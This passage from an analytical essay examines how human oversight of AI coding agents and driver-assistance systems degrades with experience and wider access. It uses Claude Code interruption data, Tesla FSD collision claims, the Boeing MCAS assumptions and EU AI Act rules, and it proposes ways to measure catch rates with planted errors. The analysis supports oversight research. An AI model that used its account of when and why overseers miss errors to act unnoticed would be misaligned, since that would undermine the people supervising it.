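Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners check each action before Claude takes it, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work while they monitor it, and step in when something goes wrong, which they may be better at recognizing. On this reading, they supervise less often but more accurately. The drivers in the Volvo study had no equivalent strategy, because a driver can't usefully check the road only at important moments.

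Experienced users may instead be supervising less. They no longer see every action in advance, and the extra interruptions may not make up for that. An interruption also comes after Claude has started work, which may be soon enough to stop it rewriting the wrong file but too late if it has already deleted a database.

The reasons people gave Claude for interrupting, or that Claude inferred, don't show whether overseers become more or less vigilant with experience. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent were to supply missing technical context or a correction, 17 per cent were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent were because the user already had enough help. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons, they interrupted to give context or a correction in only about 3 per cent of turns, and many of those interruptions would have been unrelated to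 danger.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of steps proceed without intervening. Most turns are short and may contain nothing worth stopping, so this isn't evidence of neglect. Neither the auto-approval rate nor the interruption rate shows what share of dangerous or wrong actions users catch, because neither records how many there were. The interruption figures may also leave out errors that users did catch, such as when a beginner refuses a bad command at the approval prompt.

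Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, which need more human input. And some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people who never wanted to check much and only later discovered the setting, rather than from growing complacency.

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs fewer corrections, so the staff may have been just as vigilant as before, but they also had fewer chances to practise noticing mistakes.

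### Learning, complacency and leaving

A comparison between new and experienced users mixes at least three processes. People learn how the system works and fails, they become complacent, and those who dislike it leave. Learning should raise the catch rate and complacency should lower it. Departures could raise or lower the average, even if no individual's catch rate changes.

Suppose ten people drive with a new system for the same amount of time. Five are wary and never distracted, and the other five are distracted 20 per cent of the time, so the average is 10 per cent. If the wary drivers switch the system off after two weeks because they don't trust it, the average among those still using it doubles to 20 per cent, even though no one has become more distracted.

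Something like this probably happened in the Volvo study. Reagan and colleagues think that drivers who tried Pilot Assist cautiously and then gave it up probably made the original change in behaviour look larger than it was. Pilot Assist use fell in all three groups, by about three-quarters in group B. Drivers could stop using the system without leaving the study, so keeping all the participants did not solve the problem.

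Claude Code's figures have a similar weakness. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by then had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to let Claude run alone from their first day. The group with fewer than 50 sessions includes future heavy users but also many people who were about to quit.

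The catch rate among long-term users depends on who quits. If people quit because they noticed the agent's mistakes, the remaining users will be more trusting, and the catch rate will fall. If people quit because they couldn't understand what the agent was doing, the remaining users will be more skilled, and the catch rate may rise. A single curve of behaviour against length of use doesn't show which of these happened.

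Overseers can also get worse with experience. Mitchell and colleagues revive Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument, which she called an irony of automation, that the more a system does, the less its operator practises the skills needed to step in. They also cite research in which experienced developers relied on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do, or that code must be correct if it passed the tests. The silent defects in the Python experiment would have got past anyone who relied on the tests in this way. If task knowledge is what most helps people catch errors, overseers who hand the task to a machine for years could lose more of that ability than they gain from experience with the machine. But Mitchell and colleagues don't measure how quickly overseers lose their skills.

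On balance, the evidence doesn't show that newcomers are generally less vigilant overseers. Some drivers start out cautious and relax within weeks, while others are relaxed from the start. Even new Claude Code users ran a fifth of their sessions without manual approval, though the default was to ask. Experience seems to reduce routine checking more reliably than it improves the checking that remains, but nobody has followed the same people for months and measured how many real errors they caught.

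### When everyone starts at once

When a product grows slowly, some users are still cautious, some have relaxed, and some have recently had a scare. A giveaway or a new default puts a very large number of people at the same stage on the same day. If most of them relax after a few weeks, they will do so at about the same time, many before they have seen the system fail. This is an inference from the studies of individual users, and no one has measured it in a real user base.

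This is plausible if dangerous mistakes are rare. Suppose the software makes one every 1,000 miles, and a trial driver uses it for 50 miles a month. If the mistakes occur at random, the driver has a 95 per cent chance of seeing none in the first month and 55 per cent in a year. In the Volvo study, groups A and B became more distracted within four weeks. Most trial drivers would therefore have had time to become complacent without seeing a dangerous mistake they could learn from. Those who then paid to keep the software would tend to be drivers who had never seen it make one.

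An average across all users could hide this decline in checking for as long as the product keeps growing. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so about half of its users at the end of that period were probably new. Suppose new users let Claude run unapproved in 20 per cent of sessions, experienced users do so in 40 per cent, and each group accounts for half of all sessions. The average is 30 per cent. It stays there while newcomers keep arriving at the same rate, even though each user is gradually checking less, and it rises towards 40 per cent once growth slows. Similarly, the length of a typical turn hardly changed over several months, which Anthropic thought was to be expected when inexperienced users keep joining.

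The inference could fail for several reasons. If many newcomers are like group C, their catch rate is low from the first day, with no cautious period to lose. If the software often makes minor mistakes, such as braking for no reason, these may keep people wary of dangerous mistakes, although the players who found common items and missed rare ones give some reason to doubt this. People can also learn from other people's failures, and a large user base produces widely reported failures sooner than a small one. None of these studies tested whether a news story about a stranger's crash makes a driver watch the next red light more carefully, or for how long.

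## What happens to a safety claim when the overseers change?

When a company reports how often its product does harm, it is measuring the machine together with the people who were watching it at the time. If other people then join them, the figure can become wrong. How wrong depends on how much each group uses the system, how often the machine makes dangerous errors for that group, and how many of those errors the group catches:

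harm per use = the sum, over all user groups, of share of use × machine error rate × (1 − catch rate)

### From 100,000 users to a million

Suppose an AI agent has 100,000 users, who catch 60 per cent of its dangerous errors. The developer makes it free, and another 900,000 people join, but they catch only 20 per cent. Everyone uses the agent equally often, and it makes one dangerous error per user per year.

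| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average catch rate | 60% | 24% |
| Missed errors per 1,000 errors | 400 | 760 |
| Missed errors per year | 40,000 | 760,000 |

The average share of errors that users catch drops to 24 per cent because the original users now account for only a tenth of the use (0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20 = 24). Total misses rise 19-fold, since there are ten times as many users and the average user misses 1.9 times as many errors. The developer would have to cut the agent's error rate by about 47 per cent to return harm per use to its old level, and by about 95 per cent to return the yearly total of missed errors to 40,000.

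Harm per use matters most to someone deciding whether to use the agent. A regulator may care more about total harm, especially if it falls on other people. But even a 19-fold rise in the total doesn't prove the giveaway was a mistake, because the newcomers would also have made errors without the agent.

The original users are as safe as before, but the newcomers may be misinformed. If the developer keeps quoting 400 missed errors per 1,000, the nine in ten users who are newcomers will be relying on that figure when their own is 800.

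Equal use is a strong assumption, since many people who try a free product hardly use it. If each newcomer used the agent a tenth as much as an original user, newcomers would account for 47 per cent of use. The average catch rate would be 41 per cent, and total misses would rise 2.8-fold instead of 19-fold.

### Composition and behaviour

In the example, the average catch rate falls by 36 points although nobody has become worse at catching errors. The whole fall is a composition effect, meaning that it comes from a different mix of overseers. A behaviour effect comes from the same kinds of people overseeing better or worse than before. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a formula in 1955 that separates the two. It adds up these amounts for every group:

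composition effect = (new share − old share) × average of the old and new catch rates

behaviour effect = (new catch rate − old catch rate) × average of the old and new shares

Suppose the original users also become complacent, and their catch rate drops from 60 to 50 per cent. The overall average is then 23 per cent, 37 points lower than at the start. The composition effect accounts for 31.5 points of that drop. The original users' share falls by 0.9, which subtracts 49.5 points at the average of their before and after catch rates (55 per cent), and the newcomers' share rises by 0.9, which adds 18 points at their catch rate of 20 per cent. The behaviour effect accounts for the other 5.5 points, which is the 10-point drop in the original users' catch rate multiplied by their average share, 0.55.

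When the mix changes this much, the split depends heavily on which shares are used as weights. The same 10-point drop would count for 10 points using only the old shares, but 1 point using only the new ones. The newcomers also have no catch rate from before they joined, so the calculation must use an assumed rate, here 20 per cent.

The result also depends on the choice of groups. Suppose a company divides its users into those who pay and those who don't, and this year's free users are less careful people than last year's. The formula will count this as a behaviour effect, even though no individual has changed. The calculation is still worth attempting, because the average can stay steady when skilled newcomers make up for complacency among everyone else.

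### When widening does no harm

A lower catch rate does not prove that harm has increased, because newcomers may use the system for safer tasks. If newcomers miss 80 per cent of dangerous errors and the original users miss 40 per cent, but the agent makes half as many such errors on newcomers' tasks, both groups miss the same number per use. Harm per use then stays the same, although the overall catch rate falls from 60 to 27 per cent.

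The formula also counts every missed error equally. The errors newcomers miss may be less serious, such as a spoiled holiday plan rather than a wiped company database. But programmers are more likely to have a backup, which reduces the damage. A fuller calculation would multiply each group's term by the average damage from an error that group misses.

An agent may also improve faster than its oversight gets worse. If the agent in the original example made 60 per cent fewer errors after the giveaway, harm per use would fall by 24 per cent, even with a catch rate of 24 per cent.

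### Tesla's seven times fewer collisions

Tesla claims on a page for owners, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, that FSD "keeps you safer with 7x fewer major and minor collisions". Its chief financial officer reportedly went further, calling a car using FSD "10x safer" than a human-driven one, according to a letter published by Senator Markey's office.

Tesla's safety claims are about drivers as well as software. Its *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence for European regulators, attributes the company's low collision rates partly to drivers' ability to take over and to the monitoring that keeps them engaged.

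Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reports that Teslas with FSD on had 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles in North America, or one every 5.1 million miles. It gives the US average as one every 699,000 miles, about seven times as often.

Philip Koopman, who works on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to using that average in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) because the average US car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that new cars have. He thinks the useful comparison is with the same kind of Tesla when FSD is off. *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (Drive Tesla Canada, 2026) puts that at one major collision every 2.2 million miles for Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. So even with FSD off, these cars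 go about three times as far between major collisions as the average US vehicle. If the software accounted for the whole remaining difference, FSD would increase that distance by a factor of about 2.3.

Tesla also counts crashes differently for its own cars than for the US average. It bases the US figure on police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, but counts its own major collisions mostly by whether an airbag or similar device went off. A car can need towing without such a device going off, so the difference favours Tesla. But people don't report every crash to the police, which makes the US average look better than it is. Tesla had no comparable national count of minor collisions, so it estimated one by assuming that US drivers overall have the same ratio of minor to major collisions as people driving Teslas manually.

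Tesla's European submission contains a better comparison because it separates types of road. In 2025, cars with FSD on had 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile on arterial roads than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, 50 per cent fewer on urban collector roads and 40 per cent fewer on local roads (factors of about 3.2, 2 and 1.7). Separating the roads matters because 63 per cent of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46 per cent of the manual miles.

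Tesla acknowledges that these figures are not causal estimates and don't account for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was. It doesn't list differences between drivers among the missing factors. People who use FSD may be more careful than those who don't, or may use it mainly when the driving is easy. If they take over whenever things look difficult, the hardest miles are counted as manual driving. Some crashes that drivers take over too late to prevent are also counted as manual, because Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the software was on within five seconds of it. Koopman notes that the federal reporting window is 30 seconds, and that surprised drivers can need more than five seconds to respond.

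Koopman concludes that nothing useful follows from the November 2025 figures. That seems fair for the factor of seven. The later comparison by road type is some evidence that supervised FSD has fewer collisions than manual driving, but it could easily exaggerate the difference.

### Goodall's correction for roads and age

The same problem affected Tesla's older figures for Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system. Goodall (2023) reanalysed Tesla's quarterly reports from July 2018 to March 2021 in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*. On average, Teslas had 43 per cent fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on than with only active safety features on.

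But 93 per cent of the Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30 per cent of the other miles. In a national study of 3,500 drivers, cars crashed about twice as often per mile off the freeway as on it. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, used that ratio to estimate what each crash rate would have been if 28 per cent of the miles in both groups had been on freeways, as in the national study.

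In the first quarter of 2021, for example, the rate with Autopilot was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles, with 93 per cent of those miles on freeways. If crashes are 2.01 times as frequent per mile off freeways, that implies rates of about 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. At 28 per cent freeway driving, the Autopilot rate becomes 38.6. The rate without Autopilot hardly changes, from 48.8 to 49.5, because those drivers already had a fairly typical mix of roads. The gap between the two rates shrinks from 51 to 22 per cent. Averaged over all eleven quarters, it shrinks from 43 to 10 per cent, and in two quarters the adjusted rate was higher with Autopilot on.

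Goodall then adjusted for drivers' ages. In a 2018 survey of 424 Tesla owners, fewer than 1 per cent were under 25, compared with 12 per cent of licensed US drivers. Drivers under 25 crash about twice as often as average. If Tesla owners had the same mix of ages as other drivers, their crash rates would be about 11 per cent higher. The adjustment applied to driving both with and without Autopilot, so it mainly affects comparisons with the general public.

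The 11 per cent figure is also the closest these studies come to estimating how a change in the mix of Tesla's drivers would affect the crash rate. But the age groups' crash rates come from ordinary driving, and someone who drives well may supervise an automated system badly. So a giveaway that brought in younger drivers could change the crash rate by much more than 11 per cent, or by less.

Goodall's data on road use came from 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, mostly around Boston. He had to assume that the national ratio between freeway and other crashes also held for Teslas, and to count every road with a speed limit of at least 55 miles per hour as a freeway. The 10 per cent is therefore a rough estimate. It also describes Autopilot several years ago, not today's FSD, which works on city streets. *A Note on Tesla’s Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes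 how Tesla revised the figures in its past reports in January 2022 to fit the categories it had begun using in 2021.

### More miles and more drivers

FSD's user base was changing while Tesla collected its figures. North American cars with the Hardware 4 computer drove 422 million FSD miles in 2024 and 1.9 billion in 2025, by Tesla's count. The increase accounts for more than three-quarters of the 2025 miles, and it may have come from new users or from existing users who relied on the software more.

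The count rose from 37 million miles in the first quarter of 2024 to 149 million in the second, which included most of Tesla's free trial month. It was still 141 million in the third quarter, so the trial can't explain the whole increase unless many people kept the software afterwards.

Tesla also reports that results improved on non-highway roads between 2024 and 2025. This is evidence against the fear that more users must mean more harm per mile. But Tesla released a major software update at the end of 2024, and the improved software may have more than offset a decline in the average driver's supervision. The collision rate combines the effects of software and supervision, so it can't show whether supervision declined.

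An average collision rate is also a poor guide to a new user's risk. Suppose uncaught software errors caused all 715 major collisions, and the drivers had caught 99 per cent of the dangerous errors. Newcomers who caught 98 per cent would crash twice as often, and their "seven times fewer" collisions would become less than four times fewer. The real effect would be smaller because other motorists cause many collisions, but the claim would still overstate the safety benefit for someone who supervises worse than the average driver in the data.

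### The pilots in Boeing's assessment

Tesla's figures at least include what drivers actually did. The safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX used an assumption about how pilots would respond as part of the case for approving the aircraft.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that automatically moved the tail's stabiliser to push the nose down if a sensor showed that the nose was too high. On two flights, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, faulty sensor readings activated MCAS shortly after take-off. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

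The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, then examined Boeing's assessment. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), lists four assumptions about an unwanted movement of this kind: pilots would readily recognise it and be able to counter it with the normal controls; doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength; they would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls; and they would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised.

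Partly because of these assumptions, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and this classification determined how strict the system's requirements were. In terms of the harm formula, Boeing assumed a catch rate close to 100 per cent and chose the safeguards accordingly. US regulations and guidance allowed such assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots responded to the stabiliser moving, but it had not simulated the sensor fault that could cause the movement. On the real flights, that fault also made the captain's control column shake, as a warning of a stall, and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first.

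A third crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft on the flight before the first crash. They countered the software several times, used two switches to cut it off, and flew on to their destination. The next crew countered it more than 20 times but crashed. In the second accident, the crew appear to have used the cut-off switches and later turned the system back on. Three flights are far too few to calculate a catch rate, but they show that trained crews can respond very differently to much the same failure. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how the alerts would affect pilots, and asked the aviation regulator to develop ways of testing such assumptions.

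The MAX is relevant here because an assumed catch rate isn't tied to a particular group of people. If an assessment doesn't record whose performance it relies on, nobody can tell when those people have been replaced. The MAX is not a case of a widening user base, and the NTSB did not conclude that less skilled pilots caused the crashes. Clint Balog, an aviation expert quoted by the Daily Herald, thought better testing could help account for differences in skill and experience among airline pilots, and the differences are surely larger among people who own a car or a laptop.

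### Proving the safety driver's performance

Developers of self-driving cars also rely on paid safety drivers, who are ready to take over during tests on public roads. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a developer should have to make a safety case for the driver as well as for the car. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The case they propose must show that the driver is alert, can respond in time and then does the right thing, and that the car fails in ways a person can realistically supervise.

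Their calculation applies the harm formula to a single group, multiplying the car's failure rate by the share of failures the driver doesn't handle. But they add that the driver's performance depends on how often the car fails. When it fails every few minutes, the driver expects trouble and pays attention. When failures are uncommon but still too frequent to be safe, the driver may lose focus. Koopman (2019), summarizing the paper, calls this the "valley of degraded supervision". Once failures are rare enough, the car and driver together are acceptably safe even if the driver is inattentive.

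Suppose a car's software makes a dangerous error every 10 miles and the driver catches 99.9 per cent of these errors. One error gets through every 10,000 miles. Engineers then improve the software until it makes an error only every 1,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only 90 per cent. One error still gets through every 10,000 miles, so the road is no safer even though the software makes a hundredth as many errors.

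This weakens the argument that a developer can make up for worse overseers by improving the agent. In the earlier example, cutting the agent's errors by 47 per cent restored the old level of harm only because the catch rate stayed at 24 per cent. If users check less as the agent improves, its errors have to fall by more than 47 per cent.

Koopman calls it "dangerously incorrect" to assume that supervision can become less rigorous as the software matures. Yet companies usually widen access at about that stage. Tesla, for example, dropped its Safety Score requirement after more than a year of testing with customers.

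Koopman's curves use hypothetical data, so they don't show how deep the valley is or whether a given product is in it. In the search experiments, people missed more targets when targets were rare, which supports the general direction of the curves. Tesla's improving results off the highway suggest that better software can still more than make up for any loss of attention. Koopman and Osyk wrote about professional testers, but they suggest that a similar approach could help analyse highly capable driver assistance in ordinary cars.

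Such an approach would mean questioning how Tesla uses evidence from its own engineering drivers. In Europe, Tesla's test cars drove 793,000 miles with FSD without a collision that it blamed on the software's performance. Manually driven Teslas have one major collision every 2.2 million miles, and even at that rate there would be a 70 per cent chance of no major collision in 793,000 miles. Tesla also found that the engineering drivers had checked a mirror, a window or the screen in more than 90 per cent of lane changes, and concluded that FSD does not make people complacent when the car starts a manoeuvre. But those drivers' job was to test the car, so the conclusion doesn't automatically apply to someone on a free trial.

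Tesla does have evidence about customers. In North America, drivers had received an attention warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5 per cent of 513 million lane changes. This is more relevant, but it depends on the monitoring system detecting when a driver isn't paying attention. The average could also include a small group of drivers who get warnings all the time. A safety case for a wider release would need a separate figure for new users.

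### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has three articles that bear on overseers' competence. None of them sets a minimum catch rate.

Article 4 originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. This roughly means having the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty to reduce the burden on companies, especially smaller ones. Companies now have to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the amendments.

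Articles 14 and 26 are stricter but apply only to high-risk systems. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer (the organisation or person using the system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

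The 2026 regulation postponed these two articles without changing their wording. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. As of December 2026, only Article 4 applies.

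These rules suit organisations that choose their overseers. A company that screens job applicants with AI will have to assign competent people to oversee it. But Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the amended text, shows that somebody using AI for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer, so nobody has a duty under Article 26 to check whether that person is competent. Article 4 doesn't cover that person either, because it applies to a company's staff and others who operate AI on its behalf, not its customers.

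The law therefore sets the fewest requirements for overseers who arrive through consumer giveaways. The deployer rules would not cover a retired person who installed OpenClaw at home, and the Act also exempts most open-source systems that are not high-risk. A business whose programmers use Claude Code has to support their AI literacy, but Articles 14 and 26 would not normally apply, because a general coding agent is not usually a high-risk system.

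Cars are also mostly outside these rules. The laws listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I include the rules for approving motor vehicles. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products under those laws, and Articles 4, 14 and 26 are not among them. Vehicle and traffic law governs whether a driver is fit to supervise FSD.

Even a high-risk system may not be reassessed when its overseers change. A provider has to reassess a system after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition, which covers unplanned changes to the system that affect its compliance or alter its intended purpose. A provider whose instructions restricted a product to trained radiologists might alter that purpose by offering the product to everyone, because the intended purpose depends partly on the conditions of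 use in the instructions. But if the instructions never restricted who could use the product, having ten times as many users with less training would probably not count as a modification, because the system itself would be the same.

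## How can the effect be measured?

A company has to measure the catch rate before and after widening access to learn whether the change lowers it. Most products record something easier to count, such as clicks or takeovers, which can change a lot while the catch rate stays the same.

### Measures that mislead

An approval rate depends on what the agent proposes as well as on how carefully users read. Suppose users refuse 60 per cent of an agent's bad commands and approve everything else. If 50 of every 1,000 commands are bad, users approve 97 per cent overall. If a better model halves the number of bad commands, the approval rate rises to 98.5 per cent, although users still catch 60 per cent of them. The rate can also fall without anyone becoming more careful. If users of the original model write a rule that lets 600 harmless commands through without a prompt, they refuse the same 30 commands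 out of 400, and the approval rate drops to 92.5 per cent.

A count of interventions has the same weakness, because drivers also take over more often when the software gets worse, on harder roads or when they are in a hurry.

Counting corrections to a text isn't much better. Axon, a police equipment and software company, makes Draft One, an AI tool that drafts police reports from body camera audio. According to the *Draft One User Guide* (2026), a force can require officers to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the words before submitting a report. Moving or deleting words counts as changing them. An officer could therefore meet the requirement without correcting any errors, and an officer who carefully checked an accurate draft would fail it.

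Time on screen is more informative, at least within one task. In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent longer on the tasks where they fixed a silent defect. They also spent 62 per cent of that time not typing, presumably reading or thinking, compared with 42.5 per cent when they missed the defect. Typing speed, cursor movement and heart rate did not distinguish the two outcomes, and the eye-tracking results were inconsistent.

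Time on screen is an unreliable measure of how carefully users review an agent's work, because it can include time when they are away from the computer. It also rises when the agent writes more, when the user reads slowly or when the interface is unfamiliar. New users probably read more slowly and know the interface less well, so widening access could raise the average time without raising the share of the agent's errors that users catch.

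Self-reported confidence was high in that experiment whether or not people had found the defect, and a reassuring interface or an advertisement could raise it further. Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked better, but only when the researchers compared answers from the same person. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they fixed. But people who generally rated themselves higher did not check more than those who rated themselves lower. Since new and experienced users are different people, such ratings can't show which group checks better.

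### Planting errors

A seeded error avoids these problems because the organisation that plants it knows it is there. Airports have used this method for many years under the name threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and immediately learns whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. If not, staff inspect the bag further. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

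The planted errors should resemble mistakes that the machine really makes. Those in Axon's Draft One don't meet this standard. As of May 2026, a police force can still choose to have the software insert "obvious errors" into drafts. Axon gives the example of an international spy network that turns out to be a group of highly trained squirrels. An officer who removes that error has read the sentence, but could still easily miss that the draft attributes a threat to the wrong person.

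The errors also have to be equally difficult before and after access widens. In the Python experiment, participants fixed the silent defect in 8 per cent of attempts at one task and 75 per cent of attempts at another. If a company tested its early users with these two defects equally often, they would catch about 42 per cent. If it then used the harder defect for three-quarters of the later tests, equally capable users would catch only about 25 per cent. Drawing errors at random from one large collection largely prevents such shifts in difficulty. For airports, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library that is representative of the items screeners need to find, and allowing for factors that affect difficulty, such as the angle of the item and the complexity of the bag.

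An outside organisation could keep the collection, so that a company couldn't design its warnings around those particular errors. When Anthropic tested auto mode, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, similarly kept a set of attacks hidden from Anthropic and used them to check whether Anthropic's improvements worked on new attacks.

Planted errors should be rare, because people miss more when there is little to find. A company that put a fake in every tenth permission prompt would probably overestimate the catch rate in ordinary use. But rarer fakes take longer to produce results. Someone who answers 50 prompts a day, with one fake per 1,000, will see a fake about every 20 days. The airport put fakes in 2.9 per cent of bags, far more often than real bombs or guns turn up. Airports do this partly to keep screeners alert, but that effect is a drawback for a company that only wants to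 measure the catch rate. The company should at least test at the same rate before and after widening access, and at random points in a session.

A planted error also has to be harmless if nobody catches it. In the test with 1,053 people, only the text of the prompt was fake. Draft One blocks officers from copying or submitting a report until they have removed every planted error. Planting errors in cars is harder, since there is no safe way to make one pull away at a red light in front of real traffic. Those tests should take place in a simulator or on a test track, where drivers know they are in a study and probably pay more attention.

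On public roads, a carmaker would have to look for real errors in its recordings. If 1.5 million drivers on a free trial each covered 50 miles a month with the software on, and it made one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, they would face 75,000 dangerous mistakes a month. That is plenty of data, but the mistakes would be hard to find, especially those that no driver reacted to and that did not cause a crash.

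Scoring means recording whether the person stopped the error without help. With Draft One, every submitted report would score 100 per cent, because officers can't submit a report until they have removed the planted errors. A more useful figure would be the share of planted errors that officers had removed before they first tried to submit. The audit entries that Axon describes show who requested a draft and who signed for it, but not which errors each person caught.

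A fair score also needs harmless test items, since a user who refuses everything catches every error. A company could plant unusual but safe commands and count how many people refuse them. Buser and colleagues could not calculate such a false-alarm rate because the airport's system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners had rejected many of those for containing too much liquid or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out.

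Afterwards, overseers should learn that the error was fake. Otherwise, people who caught it may distrust the agent for an error it didn't make, and people who missed it learn nothing. But this feedback can also improve their later performance, as it seemed to in the Python experiment, so each person's first planted error gives the cleanest measure of their normal oversight. Buser and colleagues warn that feedback can also mislead, because a screener who learns that a bag contains no fake threat may wrongly assume that it contains no real threat either.

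### Do planted errors predict real ones?

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. Buser and colleagues used 1,184 of these tests to check whether scores on the fake images reflected screeners' ability to find real items. Screeners found 79 per cent of the items. Those who did better on the fake images were more likely to find the real items, and the odds of finding one rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in the fake-image score.

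However, screeners caught a larger share of the fake images than of the items in the covert tests. Earlier research at an international airport found that screeners considered about a third of such fake images unrealistic. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing groups than for estimating how many real errors people catch.

Even a comparison between groups could be biased if experienced users have learned to recognise the fakes. Scores rose over the four years, although the airport replaced at least 10 per cent of the images each year. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images.

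Checking a machine's real output avoids the need for artificial errors. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that Axon's Draft One did not save its original drafts, so a police force could not tell how often officers corrected the software's mistakes. Axon later announced an option to keep the drafts, which is off by default. If a force turned it on, a checker could compare a sample of drafts with the camera recordings, list the mistakes and see which ones remained in the final reports. The share that officers had corrected would be their catch rate for real errors, excluding any the checker missed.

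### How many tests are enough?

Suppose early users really catch 40 per cent of planted errors and later users 30 per cent. A small study could miss this difference by chance. Researchers commonly want an 80 per cent probability of detecting a real difference (the study's power), and accept a 5 per cent probability of a false alarm when there is none. For two catch rates p₁ and p₂ with an average of p̄, the number of tests needed in each group is:

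n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power. With rates of 0.40 and 0.30, the two terms in the brackets are about 1.322 and 0.563. Squaring their sum and dividing by 0.01 gives about 356 tests per group.

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many tests. Distinguishing a reviewer group that catches 40 per cent of errors from one that catches 35 per cent takes about 1,470 tests per group. Distinguishing 99 per cent from 98 per cent takes about 2,300 per group, so a study with a few hundred tests could easily overlook a doubling of missed errors.

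The formula assumes that the tests are independent, and the simplest way to ensure this is to test each person once. Repeated tests of one person add less information, because a careless person will tend to miss most of them. To allow for this, a company can multiply the required number of tests by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of tests per person and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same person. With ten tests per person and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7, so the company would need about 1,320 tests per group, from 132 people.

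Judging an individual takes far more testing than judging a group. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average screener caught less than 90 per cent of them. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70 per cent of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. If a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 would have taken 357 images per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the last, when most screeners scored so highly that they were hard to tell apart. None of them had seen that many images. A software company could therefore discover that its new users are poor overseers as a group long before it could identify which individuals are.

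### Following users by joining date

Once a company can measure the catch rate, it still has to separate the effect of widening from everything else that changed. It can start by grouping users by when they joined. Suppose a product became free in June, and the company tested users with planted errors in January and June:

| Joined in | Tested in January | Tested in June |
|---|---|---|
| January | 45% | 35% |
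| June | not yet users | 30% |

In their first month, the June joiners caught a share of errors 15 points lower than the January joiners had in theirs. The two groups had equal experience, but the software had changed between January and June. When both groups took the test in June, using the same software, the gap was 5 points, but the January joiners had had five more months to learn or become complacent.

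Choosing different columns can't solve this, because a person's joining date and time since joining together determine the date of the test. The company therefore has to assume that something stayed constant. If the tests used the same set of errors and the software's updates didn't change how easy those errors were to spot, the 15-point gap reflects who joined and what they were told when they joined.

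The January joiners' fall from 45 to 35 per cent could also be misleading, because some of them will have left. If those who stayed had scored only 38 per cent in January, their score fell by 3 percentage points, not 10. The company should compare the results of those who stayed with their own earlier results, and report how many left.

### Reweighting the early users

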